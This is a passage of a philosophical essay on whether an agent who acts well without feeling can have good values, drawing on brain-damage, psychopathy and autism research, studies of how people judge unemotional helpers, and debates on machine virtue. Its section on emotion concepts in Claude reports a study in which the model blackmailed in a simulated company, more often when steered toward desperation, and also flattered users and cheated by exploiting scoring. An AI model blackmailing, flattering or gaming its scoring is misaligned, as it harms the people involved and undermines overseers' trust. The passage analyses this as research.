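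Koenigs and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that the patients rely on explicit rules, one against harming people and another in favour of doing the most good. Both rules forbid abandoning a baby to be rid of it, but they conflict about smothering one to save a group, and most people's emotional reaction to the harm then helps them decide. Since the eight scenarios in which everyone rejected the act were as emotionally charged as the others, the patients must have been able to reject a horrifying act without the usual horror. This supports the view that an agent like nurse B could judge correctly in most cases. Where the patients disagreed with most people, a utilitarian would say that the patients were right and everyone else was squeamish. The experiment therefore suggests that emotion influences these judgements, but does not show that it improves them.

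Other researchers have repeated the main result with different patients, but its explanation is less secure. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, although accepting would leave them better off. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that rejecting is the less utilitarian choice, so reduced emotion cannot be the whole explanation. Koenigs and colleagues reply that an insulting offer provokes anger, which these patients control badly, whereas the scenarios call for concern about other people. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it can explain both more utilitarian choices and fewer. The scenarios were also imaginary, and people who say they would smother a baby may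 be wrong about what they would do.

The way the patients judge intentions is a bigger problem for Nurse B's defenders. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that the patients base moral judgements mainly on outcomes, and are more lenient than other people toward someone who tries to cause harm and fails. A nurse with this fault would not be greatly troubled by a colleague who put poison in a drip that happened to be disconnected. But the patients' fault may come from difficulty thinking about things that aren't in front of them, such as another person's plans, rather than from a lack of feeling. Nurse B has no such difficulty, so she could still condemn the colleague.

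### Roskies's real amoralists

EVR could say what a person ought to do and then not do it. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Roskies argues that patients like him are real amoralists. She argues that defenders of motivational internalism must either weaken the view until it is no longer interesting or keep a substantive version that is false. The substantive version says that anyone who believes it is right to do something has some motivation to do it. Roskies argues that the patients have these beliefs, since they learned moral concepts before their injuries, reason normally and agree with other people about what is wrong. She thinks they lack the motivation because they neither act on the beliefs nor show the bodily responses that usually accompany them.

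The philosopher Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral language, reason well and are unmoved, but doubts that they believe what they say. People can work out what follows from a moral claim without accepting it. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that this would not explain the patients' answers. Someone who accepts only that selling people is wrong *if* enslaving them is wrong could not answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" without a view on whether slavery is wrong. The patients answer such questions as other people do, so they must accept some moral claims outright.

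Cholbi also argues that the patients' reports about their own moral beliefs are unreliable, because people cannot justifiably attribute a belief to themselves unless they can attribute it to others. Roskies answers that Fermat knew he believed his last theorem when he had no grounds for thinking that anyone else did. She adds that the patients have difficulty with other people's emotions, but pass the usual tests of understanding that someone else has a false belief. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) confirms the difficulty with emotions, reporting that 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than 23 healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal signs of emotion. A nurse with this difficulty may still know that patients have a right to the truth.

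Roskies has the better of this exchange, but her argument is more vulnerable where she and Cholbi agree that the patients are unmotivated. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine object that the patients are motivated. Internalism requires only *some* motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh or bad planning can frustrate. EVR may have wanted to keep his promises but been too disorganised to do so. A weak skin conductance response to a picture of a disaster shows that a man is less aroused by it, but not that he has no inclination to help the victims. Stronger evidence that a patient lacked motivation would be that he judged he ought to help someone, knew he could do so easily and without sacrifice, and still made no move. The experiment with the stranger's tragedy comes closest, but it did not establish that the patients thought they ought to give more.

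Even if Roskies is right, and a patient is like Barak in his depression, we learn little from the patient about nurse B, whose judgments motivate her. In Roskies's account of the brain, the ventromedial cortex connects moral thinking to the systems for both emotion and motivation, so damage to it should weaken both. If the patient doesn't act, his lack of feeling may not be the reason. Studying him therefore cannot show whether a person could lose her feelings and keep her motives.

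### Damage in childhood

EVR had 35 years to acquire his values before the operation, so we can't tell from his case whether a person could acquire them without normal emotion. Roskies thinks people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts but not to keep them. Similarly, damage to the hippocampus prevents people from forming new memories but leaves many old ones intact.

The childhood cases fit this idea. Schneider and Koenigs describe J.P., who was born with damage to both frontal lobes. As a small child, he showed little regard for other people or for safety. His intelligence was average, but by adolescence he lied constantly, stole cars and got into fights, and his school expelled him. Patients studied later who had suffered the damage early in life behaved similarly. A group of them, given scenarios like those Koenigs and colleagues had used, approved of some clearly self-serving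 violence that patients damaged in adulthood rejected.

This is better evidence that emotion helps people acquire values than that it helps people keep them. It is still indirect, because the region does more than produce emotion. People who suffer the damage as adults are slow to learn which of two decks of cards pays better, and slow to change decks when the payments change. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right that desire is tied to reward, a child with this damage might fail to acquire good desires because he learns badly from reward, whether or not he also feels too little. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on the region, says that the precise mechanisms behind the patients' social problems remain unclear.

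### Psychopaths who know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines shallow emotion and a lack of remorse with manipulative and antisocial behaviour. Researchers have asked whether psychopaths misunderstand morality or understand it and don't care. If they misunderstand it because they lack feeling, nurse B may misunderstand it too, however well she behaves.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* explains that all of them were in psychiatric hospitals and that the psychopaths were legally classified as having "Psychopathic Disorder". Blair asked them about acts that break moral rules, such as hitting another child, and acts that break conventions, such as talking in class. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it,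 but that talking would be fine. The psychopaths hardly made this distinction. Surprisingly, they treated conventions as though no authority could suspend them. They might have misunderstood the difference, or thought that condemning everything would impress people who could recommend their release.

Aharoni and colleagues tried to exclude the second explanation in 2012. They told 109 offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral violations, so calling everything wrong would no longer work. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. *Psychopaths and blame* questions this result because knowing the proportion makes the task easier, and an intelligent person can sort the acts by noticing how other people use moral words, much as Smith's blind woman names colours with an instrument. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance. Offenders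 who scored high on the emotional traits of psychopathy also did somewhat worse, a difference hidden by the total scores. So offenders without much feeling can often draw the distinction, but some may do so by working out what other people would say.

In 2010 Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. They gave fourteen psychopathic offenders dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and found the same pattern of judgements as in healthy people and other offenders. This is evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong. The claim that they don't care is based on the offenders' behaviour and diagnosis, since the dilemmas didn't measure how much they cared. *Rational, emotional, or both?* considers the same explanation and adds that people with psychopathic traits find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others do. It also reports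 that these traits are associated with utilitarian choices but not with utilitarian judgements. People with these traits may agree that they shouldn't push a man off a bridge to save several others, but say that they would push him anyway.

The evidence is mixed. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists several studies in which psychopathy made no difference to people's decisions about dilemmas, and several in which it made them more utilitarian. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any response to a victim's distress. In its own samples of ordinary volunteers, psychopathic traits did affect some judgements about harming others. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that asked some people whether they personally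 found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

Even if psychopaths understood morality perfectly, they would be a biased sample of people with little feeling. The diagnosis depends partly on antisocial conduct, so a man with shallow emotions who spent his life nursing the sick would be unlikely to receive it. We therefore cannot learn how many such men there are by studying diagnosed psychopaths. Psychopaths also have many desires of their own, and when they behave well, their motives are likely to resemble nurse A's.

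Psychopathic offenders may not lack the capacity for empathy either. Scheffer and colleagues cite studies in which such offenders did not empathise spontaneously but did when encouraged. If that is right, they stand badly toward pity in Aristotle's sense, because they can feel it but usually don't. Nurse B cannot feel pity at all, which is odd in a person but is not the same fault.

### Conscientious people and the outdated view of autism

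In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people to argue that a lack of empathy does not explain why psychopaths are amoral. She noted that researchers described both groups as lacking empathy, yet autistic people do not seem to share the psychopath's indifference to morality. Some of them, she wrote, become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010). Kennett concluded that autistic people's moral thinking supports a Kantian account of moral agency over a Humean one. If someone with little empathy can be conscientious because she wants to do what there is reason to do, moral concern does not depend on sharing other people's feelings.

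Other philosophers drew harsher conclusions from the same description of autism. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), which criticises them, reports that Deborah Barnbaum excluded autistic people from the moral community, while Nathan Stout claimed more cautiously that they struggle with the finer points of moral judgement. The reasoning is that moral agents must understand other people to know what is good for those people. But people who are sure they can guess what someone wants are often wrong, and a person who cannot guess can often ask.

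Working out what another person feels is different from being affected by it or concerned about it, but in both Kennett's argument and the harsher ones, empathy is a single thing that autistic people lack. Autistic people often have trouble working out what others feel, especially from a face or a hint, but they may still mind when they learn that someone is suffering. Psychopaths tend to understand fairly well what others feel but have little concern about it. The two groups Kennett compares therefore have different deficits. Her comparison shows that people can be conscientious without quickly sensing what others feel, but not that they can be conscientious without feeling concern, since many of her conscientious agents probably felt it.

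Autistic people have the full range of emotions, and some report feeling them very strongly. The outdated idea that they lack feelings comes largely from confusion with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. A person with alexithymia may notice that her heart is racing but be unable to tell whether she is angry or afraid. Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed in 2013 that many emotional difficulties researchers had attributed to autism come from alexithymia instead. The two often occur together but are separate conditions. When Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia pooled the available studies in 2019, about half of the autistic participants had alexithymia, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Researchers who don't measure alexithymia can therefore easily mistake its effects for those of autism.

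Alexithymia may also affect moral judgement. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links it to less concern for others and, through this, to a greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several. This resembles what Koenigs and colleagues found in their patients, but a correlation between traits is weaker evidence about causes than the effects of an injury. People with alexithymia are also less like nurse B than those patients are, because someone who cannot name her fear still has it. In the terms of the first section, her emotion is muted rather than absent.

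Kennett's example suggests a way for nurse B to notice what matters. An autistic nurse who knows that she may miss signs of pain can make a rule of asking every silent patient whether anything hurts. She will sometimes discover pain that a more intuitive colleague has missed, and her method would work equally well for a nurse who felt nothing. But the autistic nurse may have adopted the rule because she felt sorry when she first realised that she had missed someone's pain. Nurse B would have needed some other reason to start asking.

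## How people judge helpers who show no feeling

Nurse B's patients cannot see her reasons, so they have to guess what kind of person she is from what she does and from her face, which never changes. Psychologists study such guesses by describing a helper to volunteers, varying what the helper feels or shows, and asking how good the helper seems. They often report the difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between the groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

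### The wrong face

Szczurek, Monin and Gross (2012), in *The Stranger Effect*, asked participants to judge people who seemed to be looking at pleasant, neutral or upsetting pictures. Some showed the expected emotion, some showed none, and some showed the wrong one. Participants rated people lower, wanted to keep further away from them, and felt more moral outrage at them when their expression was blank or wrong than when it was the expected one. They also inferred that people with a blank or wrong expression did not share their moral values. Participants generally judged a wrong expression more harshly than a blank one. However, the people they judged only reacted to pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would judge someone who behaved well but showed no feeling.

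Ames and Johar (2009), in *I'll Know What You're Like When I See How You Feel*, studied facial expressions together with conduct. They showed 91 people photographs with short stories. In one story, a colleague asks Brian on a busy Friday afternoon for an hour or two of help that isn't part of his job. Brian agrees with a smile, with a grimace, or with no particular expression. Helpers who smiled made a better impression than those who grimaced (*d* = 0.89) or looked neutral (*d* = 0.84). Participants rated the intentions of helpers who grimaced no better than those of people who did some harm, such as spilling coffee over an assistant, and looked unhappy about it.

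Participants seem to have taken a person's expression as a sign of whether he meant what he did. They were not simply rewarding a pleasant face, because a smile made people who did harm look worse.

In a second experiment with 145 people, about half followed a colleague called Alex, who helped them on five occasions and looked either pleased or neutral each time. After the first occasion, the pleased Alex scored 5.37 on a seven-point scale and the neutral one 4.73 (*d* = 0.60). After the fifth, the scores were 6.06 and 6.12. The effect of looking unhappy about harm faded in the same way. If this holds outside the laboratory, nurse B's blank face should do little to lower the opinion of colleagues who have worked with her for years, and more to lower that of a patient who arrived last night.

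### Enjoying a good deed

Some economists and psychologists argue that a person who gives to charity because it feels good is serving himself. In *Selfish or Selfless?*, Barasch, Levine and colleagues (2014) tested whether ordinary people agree, using six online experiments with 241 to 470 Americans each. In the first, participants read a survey form that a donor to a children's charity had supposedly filled in. The more emotional the donor claimed to be about the children, the higher participants rated his moral character (a correlation of 0.34), even though they also expected him to feel better after giving. The trend remained when the researchers left out the donor who was "not at all emotional", so participants weren't only penalizing a lack of feeling.

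Because donors can exaggerate their feelings on a form, the second experiment used a fictitious skin conductance reading, which participants believed measured either sympathy or personal distress. Participants rated the moral character of donors with high sympathy at 5.54 out of 7, and that of donors with low sympathy at 4.76. For high and low distress, the ratings were 5.47 and 5.21, a smaller difference in the same direction. Participants rated highly distressed donors as better people even though they thought these donors were more concerned with themselves.

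The sixth experiment compared pleasure with other rewards. Participants read about Jeff, who gives money to a soup kitchen. He scored 6.04 if he expected to feel happy and 5.66 if he expected no change in his mood (*d* of about 0.5). Expecting a tax break lowered his score from 6.16 to 5.33, and expecting his name in the newspaper lowered it from 6.24 to 5.04, both large effects (*d* of more than 1). Nurse A, who works for a bonus, resembles the Jeff who expects a tax break. Nurse B is closest to the Jeff who expects no change in his mood, and that Jeff still scored well above the middle of the scale.

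Barasch and colleagues think that people take emotion as a sign of real concern for others. Participants who saw a more emotional donor also rated his motives as more authentic, and in most of the experiments this accounted for much of the difference in ratings of his moral character. This is some evidence for their view, but the same people gave both ratings within a few minutes, so a generally favourable impression could have raised both.

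People may think less of a helper who shows no feeling even when she explains herself well. *Emotions Signal Authenticity* (2013) reports that a lack of emotion made people suspicious even when the giver had logical reasons for giving. Nurse B's answer that the patient needed his drip checked is a reason of this kind.

### The helper who was never tempted

Nurse B also has no wish to stay in her chair. The first experiments gave opposite results on whether people count this for or against her, a question that bears on Aristotle's ranking of virtue above continence.

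Starmans and Bloom (2016), in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak*, found that children aged three to eight preferred someone who did right without any wish to do wrong, while adults preferred someone who had overcome that wish. In the first of their four experiments, 65 young children and 61 adults were given stories about two children who had each promised to do something good, such as tidying up toys (*Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, press release, Association for Psychological Science). In an essay, Starmans (2017) suggested that we begin as Aristotelians and become more Kantian after the age of eight. But she accepted that adults would not admire a man more for resisting a temptation to molest a child than for never having it.

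*Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) tested adults again and found that most preferred the untempted person. The researchers first asked volunteers to invent situations in which overcoming temptation would be *more* virtuous than never feeling it, which should have favoured Starmans and Bloom's result. Then 350 other people judged ten stories based on these situations. Between 72% and 75% preferred the untempted person (*d* of almost 0.8), and no story produced a majority for the tempted person. In a further experiment with 225 people, 78% preferred the untempted person when giving in to the temptation would have harmed a stranger, and 81% did when it would have harmed a friend or sibling.

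McManus and colleagues point out that Starmans and Bloom's untempted child disliked playing outside, so she gave up nothing she wanted by tidying up. This explains part of the disagreement. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025), a working paper, varied this detail with 328 participants and stories about everyday distractions, such as television. Participants praised the tempted person more either way, but the gap fell from about 0.9 points to 0.5 on a seven-point scale when the story did not mention dislike. Whether the characters were children or adults made no difference.

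The kind of temptation seems to matter more. In another of the paper's experiments, with 310 people, participants gave the untempted person 0.45 points more praise than the tempted one when the temptation was to harm or wrong somebody. When the temptation was only to neglect a personal goal, praise did not differ overall, and the result depended on which stories participants read first. *Temptation and Virtue* counts the promise to tidy up toys among the non-moral cases, which is debatable, since a child who breaks a promise does something wrong.

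Most adults would probably rank nurse B above a colleague who longs to stay seated but gets up anyway, because a patient would suffer if nurse B stayed in her chair. But this difference would be small compared with the effect of what the nurses do. *Temptation and Virtue* reports how 141 people rated characters who did right or wrong, with or without inner conflict. Doing wrong lowered the rating by 2.85 points. Among characters who did right, inner conflict lowered it by 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. However, the untempted characters lacked only one bad desire, not feelings in general.

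### Why people look for feeling

Most of these results probably arise because people use emotion to predict what someone will do when acting well requires a sacrifice. McManus and colleagues describe two earlier experiments about returning a lost wallet that fit this idea. People thought better of a man who got off his bus and ran after the owner than of one who only had to hand the wallet over. They also thought better of someone who returned a wallet at once than of someone who thought about it first. Running shows how much trouble a man will take to be honest, and hesitation suggests he might keep a wallet with more money in it.

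A calculation with invented figures shows why expressions would matter most when people have little other evidence. Suppose that half the nurses on a ward care about their patients. A caring nurse does a small favour 90% of the time and an indifferent one 60%. A caring nurse looks pleased about it 60% of the time and an indifferent one 30%. After one favour, the probability that a nurse cares is 75% if she looked pleased and 46% if she did not. After five favours, it is 94% if she looked pleased and 81% if she did not, counting her expression only once because a nurse who looks pleased one time will probably look pleased the next. The gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 13, much as Alex's expression came to matter less. A favour that required a large sacrifice would be better evidence, like the hospital's night without a bonus, but such favours are rare, so people rely on expressions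 in the meantime.

This works only if emotion is hard to fake. Barasch and colleagues cite evidence that people trust emotion more than other kinds of communication because they see it as spontaneous, and that people can tell real smiles from posed ones. Less is known about whether they can detect faked sympathy.

It is reasonable for a patient to take most people's blank faces as a warning, because their willingness to make sacrifices to help probably depends partly on pity. The inference is wrong about nurse B, because her willingness never depended on pity.

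### Evidence of goodness, or part of it

If people treat feeling only as evidence, it should stop affecting their judgement once they know what it was evidence of, but if they treat it as part of being good, it should still count. The third experiment by Barasch and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its 470 participants saw a skin conductance reading that supposedly measured a person's distress during a film about hungry children. They then learned that the person had given a $2 bonus to charity or taken it as a gift card, or they learned nothing about the bonus. The table gives average moral character ratings out of 7, with *d* calculated from the published averages and spreads.

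| What participants knew | High distress | Low distress | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the money away | 5.41 | 4.92 | 0.55 |
| Nothing about the money | 5.25 | 4.06 | 1.22 |
| Took the gift card | 3.75 | 3.59 | 0.18 |

Knowing about the donation reduced the gap between high and low distress by more than half, as we would expect if distress is evidence of generosity. Barasch and colleagues suggest that distress raised ratings in the middle row because participants expected distressed people to donate. In support, they report that participants thought a donation more likely when they knew nothing than when they knew about the gift card, but this doesn't show that distress changed what participants expected.

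A gap of about half a point remained even for donors. That might mean that feeling is part of goodness, but a single $2 gift is also weak evidence of how a person will behave next time. The bottom row seems to support the opposite view, since distress earned almost no credit without a donation. But someone who is upset by hungry children and still takes the gift card may look weak or callous, which could cancel any credit for the feeling.

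Alex's blank face doesn't settle the question either. After he had done five favours, participants may have stopped caring whether he had feelings, or they may have decided that he must have them because he helped so often.

A better experiment would hold conduct fixed and vary only the feeling. People rarely believe assurances about future conduct, so the researchers could describe a nurse who has retired after forty years, with a complete record that includes the nights when she was honest despite serious consequences for herself. Half the participants would read that she pitied her patients, and half that she never felt anything for them. Other participants would read about the same two nurses at the start of their careers. If participants judged the two nurses differently at the start but the same after retirement, they would have been treating feeling only as evidence of conduct.

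If the gap survived, it could still be because participants thought the unfeeling nurse had worked for forty years for her pension. The story would therefore have to give both nurses the same motive, the patients' good, and the researchers would have to check that participants believed it, because people don't always accept what they read. In the fifth experiment by Barasch and colleagues, participants who had read that an article did not affect a donor's mood still put his discomfort at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study would also have to be large, because a small one could miss a real gap. It would need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.

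### What ordinary judgements can settle

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only what people think of nurse B, and they might be wrong. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours were mistaken in agreeing that people should not help slaves escape. Barasch and colleagues similarly concede that a conflict between ordinary views and a theory of altruism does not necessarily invalidate the theory. Participants' judgments might also depend on whether they had read the stories about television first, but it would be strange if nurse B's character did.

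The experiments affect how much weight to give some philosophical examples. Stocker's story about Smith, who visits the hospital out of duty, depends on our being disappointed in him. If part of that disappointment comes from a guess that he will stop visiting when someone else needs cheering up more, that part is not evidence that feeling matters in itself. The same applies to our reaction to the son who is calm about his mother's death. Readers make such guesses about everyone they meet, so they will find it hard to stop even when the author stipulates that conduct won't change.

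Ordinary judgements are also evidence about what people mean by words like "good values". Most of these researchers asked about moral character, kindness or praise, so their results are only indirect evidence about that phrase. *Temptation and Virtue* also measured how much participants thought each character valued the virtue in question, such as fairness or helping. These ratings correlated so closely with ratings of the character's morality that a statistical analysis grouped the two together. Participants gave both ratings after reading what the character did, and conduct had by far the largest effect on the morality ratings.

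In common use, saying that someone has good values seems to mean roughly that she does right because she cares about the right things. People expect caring to come with feeling and become suspicious when it doesn't. Feeling may be part of what they mean by caring, or they may just believe that caring people usually have feelings, as most people expect swans to be white but would still call a black one a swan.

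## Artificial agents that behave well

None of the patients in the clinical studies matched nurse B, because all of them still had some emotions. A machine might come closer, since a robot could reliably bring patients water for years and, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing. But the robot might be more like nurse C, who has no aims, and its conduct alone would not show which nurse it resembled.

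### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

In 2022 the philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued that AI robots can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, at least with present or foreseeable technology. They imagine a child in the path of a car. A passer-by might push the child to safety on purpose, a stone rolling down a hill might do it by accident, and a robot might do it because its designers gave it the general task of protecting children. Constantinescu and Crisp think the robot is more like the passer-by than the stone, because it has to work out what protecting a child requires on this road. They therefore accept, for the sake of argument, that the robot acts.

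They read Aristotle as saying that a virtuous person does the right thing, in the right way and with the right feelings. They think machines obviously lack the feelings, but they set this aside because defenders of virtuous machines would call the requirement too human-centred. They also grant that machines may already meet, or soon meet, two of Aristotle's three conditions for acting virtuously, namely knowing what one is doing and choosing the act for its own sake. They rest much of their case on the third, a firm character, which they say we can judge only over a whole life.

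Firmness is a surprising choice because it seems like the easiest condition for a machine to meet. Nurse C's responses are as firm as anyone could want. If character is more than steadiness, Constantinescu and Crisp need to say what a machine's steady dispositions lack. They can't do this by pointing out that we judge character over a whole life, since that only affects how long we need to observe the machine.

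They also argue that machines cannot act for the right reasons, which is hard to reconcile with what they have granted. A robot that chose to relieve a patient's thirst for its own sake would seem to have the right reason already. They say a machine calculates what to do from its training data, whereas deliberating ethically means attending to particular people in particular circumstances. But both descriptions could be true of the same agent. We could describe what happens in nurse B's brain as cells exchanging signals, and she would still be bringing water because the patient is thirsty. They add that without moral motivation machines are artificial psychopaths. This comparison is poor, because a psychopath has many desires that compete with other people's good, and a machine without motives would have none.

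Constantinescu and Crisp also say that good people differ inwardly from others, and they explain in a note that the difference is in feelings or experience, not in function. So they make the requirement they had set aside part of acting for the right reasons. Without that requirement, they have a good argument against a machine like nurse C, but not against one that acts for nurse B's reasons.

### Clockwork courage

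In *Clockwork Courage*, Okamoto (2023) accepts that robots cannot have human virtues but argues that they can have "virtual" ones. He starts from the Aristotelian view that people need the virtues to live well themselves. A robot has no happiness to aim at, so its virtues aim at the well-being of the people its actions affect. One objection is that a hammer can be excellent at driving nails without being ethically excellent. Okamoto replies that a robot works among people, so being excellent as a robot can include treating them well. He also insists that virtual virtue is a general ability to judge well in any situation, unlike a single skill such as a sniper's aim.

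The philosopher Ryan Tonkens raises another objection, using the example of a virtuous robot clown. It is kind to its audience and invents new tricks, but its owners will never let it resign. If it has the autonomy that virtue requires, its owners seem to be keeping a slave. Okamoto answers that this would be wrong only if the robot's own happiness mattered, and that virtual virtues do not require the robot to have any happiness.

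Okamoto points out that his proposal fits Driver's view of virtue as a trait that systematically does good. It also shares that view's weakness. The purpose of the robot's traits may belong only to its designers, just as the kindness in nurse C's responses belongs to the committee that wrote them. Okamoto also says that a robot soldier's "clockwork courage" counts as virtual courage if it is useful to the robot's colleagues. This standard is too weak, because a trait that helps a platoon may be disastrous for the village the platoon is attacking. His broader standard, which includes everyone the robot affects, is better. He is also right that a trait can be admirable without contributing to its owner's happiness, and the case for nurse B depends on this.

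In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst classifies virtues partly by how they achieve their good results. A *reliabilist* virtue is a disposition that reliably produces something good, whatever its cause. A *responsibilist* virtue is one governed by good motivation. On this classification, nurse C could have reliabilist moral virtues, as could nurse A while the bonus lasts, but only nurse B could have responsibilist ones. The terms make it possible to call a machine virtuous in one sense without implying that it is virtuous in the other.

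Ohlhorst thinks that existing AI systems have at most narrow, reliabilist virtues. A program that reliably makes attractive pictures has an aesthetic virtue, but he compares such virtues to those of a knife, not a knight. He recommends building on the work of Ernest Sosa, a theorist of knowledge, who treats a virtue as a competence, a disposition to succeed when one tries. A nurse who guesses the right dose shows no competence, because her success is luck. Sosa counts traits such as curiosity as auxiliary virtues, because they put a person in a position to use her other competences. Ohlhorst's example of an auxiliary virtue in a machine is an add-on that makes a chatbot check its answers against Wikipedia, a good habit that doesn't require the chatbot to care about the truth.

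Some of Ohlhorst's reasons for denying machines the motivated kind of virtue are out of date, such as his claim that machine-learning models cannot reason or plan. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) describes how language models can plan and carry out long tasks when they have software for memory and for using tools. The models can also pick out the morally relevant features of an unfamiliar case and combine them in a reasoned judgement. Ohlhorst said a sign of progress would be a system that could have a new rule explained to it and weigh that rule against other considerations instead of following it slavishly. Some models now seem to do this. But the ability to weigh reasons does not amount to a good motive, since nurse A can weigh considerations about patients' rights in a lecture without caring about patients.

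### Emotion concepts in Claude

Researchers can also look inside a language model for states that resemble emotions or motives. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that they found representations, or patterns of network activity, for 171 emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026), a preprint that discusses the same study, adds that similar emotions had similar representations, which varied mainly in pleasantness and arousal. The model also represented the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

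The team then "steered" the model by strengthening or weakening some of these patterns. In a simulation set in a company, the model used blackmail 22% of the time without steering. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered the other way. Steering also changed how often the model flattered users or cheated on tasks by exploiting the scoring.

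Sofroniew and colleagues call these states *functional emotions* because they influence the model's behaviour much as emotions influence people's. The researchers leave open whether Claude is conscious and do not claim that it feels anything. If the states are emotions and Claude feels nothing, then it has unfelt emotions, but the experiments cannot establish either condition.

One reason for doubt is that very simple tools can detect emotion concepts in text. Part of the evidence came from stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion or use a synonym. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated this procedure with new stories and word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on how people use each word. A word's vector is the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story identified the right emotion out of twelve between 41% and 51% of the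 time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. An average of word vectors doesn't feel anything, so finding an emotion concept in Claude is weak evidence of an emotion. However, this result doesn't explain why steering changed the model's behaviour.

Zare takes seriously a simple explanation for that too. People often write about desperate characters who do reckless things. A model that has learned this connection will produce more reckless behaviour when its concept of desperation is active, just as a novelist who is not desperate herself may have a desperate character rob a bank. To rule out this explanation, Zare says, researchers would need to find states that track the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text do not fully explain.

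Goldenberg and Gross object that emotions do more than change what someone says or does. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They say that Claude's emotion representations affect its output without reorganising its processing in this way. Their standard does not require a human body or conscious feeling, and they allow that a threatened group can have a collective fear if its members' attention narrows and their decisions speed up together. The standard is reasonable, but they are too quick to say that Claude fails it. They themselves complain that Sofroniew and colleagues measured mainly the model's output. Such measurements cannot show that its processing was not reorganised.

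Whatever the states are, they do not make Claude more like a compassionate nurse than like nurse B. When the researchers strengthened one emotion-like state, the model behaved worse. The 0% rate is not evidence of good values either, because an agent with no regard for anyone might also refrain from blackmail when calm. Such large changes suggest that the model's good conduct was not very firm. But the seminarians also behaved worse when hurried, and few people would conclude that they had no values.

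### Character and good values

Zare gives a fuller account than Constantinescu and Crisp of what a machine would need to have character. She distinguishes three levels of emotional organisation. Systems at the first level, including current language models, have emotion concepts that influence what they do. Systems at the second level also have internal variables that track their ability to keep working and directly change their behaviour. Zare puts some simple robots here because they regulate themselves somewhat as animals do, although they have no memory of their past. Systems at the third level also have continuity over time and an integrated self-model. She thinks only these systems could have a stable emotional character in Aristotle's sense.

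She calls each of these additions necessary for character, though she admits this is "argued rather than demonstrated". She also says a system could meet all of them and still have a vicious character. By "character" she means an organisation of *affective* dispositions, so even if she is right, good values might require less.

Zare's second level requires that something be at stake for the system itself. A language model can process the words "low battery" and then ignore or contradict them, but a flat battery stops a robot from working. She suggests giving an AI agent a limited amount of computing time that really runs out, and checking whether a shortage changes its plans in ways that a description of a shortage does not.

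Good values in general don't seem to require having something to lose. Aquinas's God has nothing to lose and still wills good to others. Fearing for her job would not improve nurse B's values and might even tempt her to hide her errors. Zare accepts that a system with an interest in preserving itself can be dangerous. Courage is an exception, because someone who cannot lose anything has no occasion to be brave. Having something to lose would also make an agent's values easier to detect, as on the hospital's night without a bonus.

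Continuity seems more important, because a concern that lasted only one conversation would hardly be a virtue. But besides lasting dispositions, Zare wants a system to remember past events as its own and let them change its expectations and commitments. A log of old conversations does not do this by itself. She also accepts a suggestion by Incao, Sciutti and Gallagher that this kind of memory rests on a more basic continuity of self-awareness, which engineers could not supply just by adding memory.

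Suppose nurse B forgot everything each night but arrived the next evening with the same concern for her patients. She could read in her notes that she had promised to visit one of them, and she would go because he was expecting her. She could not regret a mistake or be grateful for a favour, but that was already true before she lost her memory. Her values would survive the memory loss as long as her dispositions did. They might be harder to improve, since she would learn from a mistake only if reading about it changed what she did. So good values require lasting dispositions, while autobiographical memory matters mainly for regret, gratitude and other emotions about one's own past.

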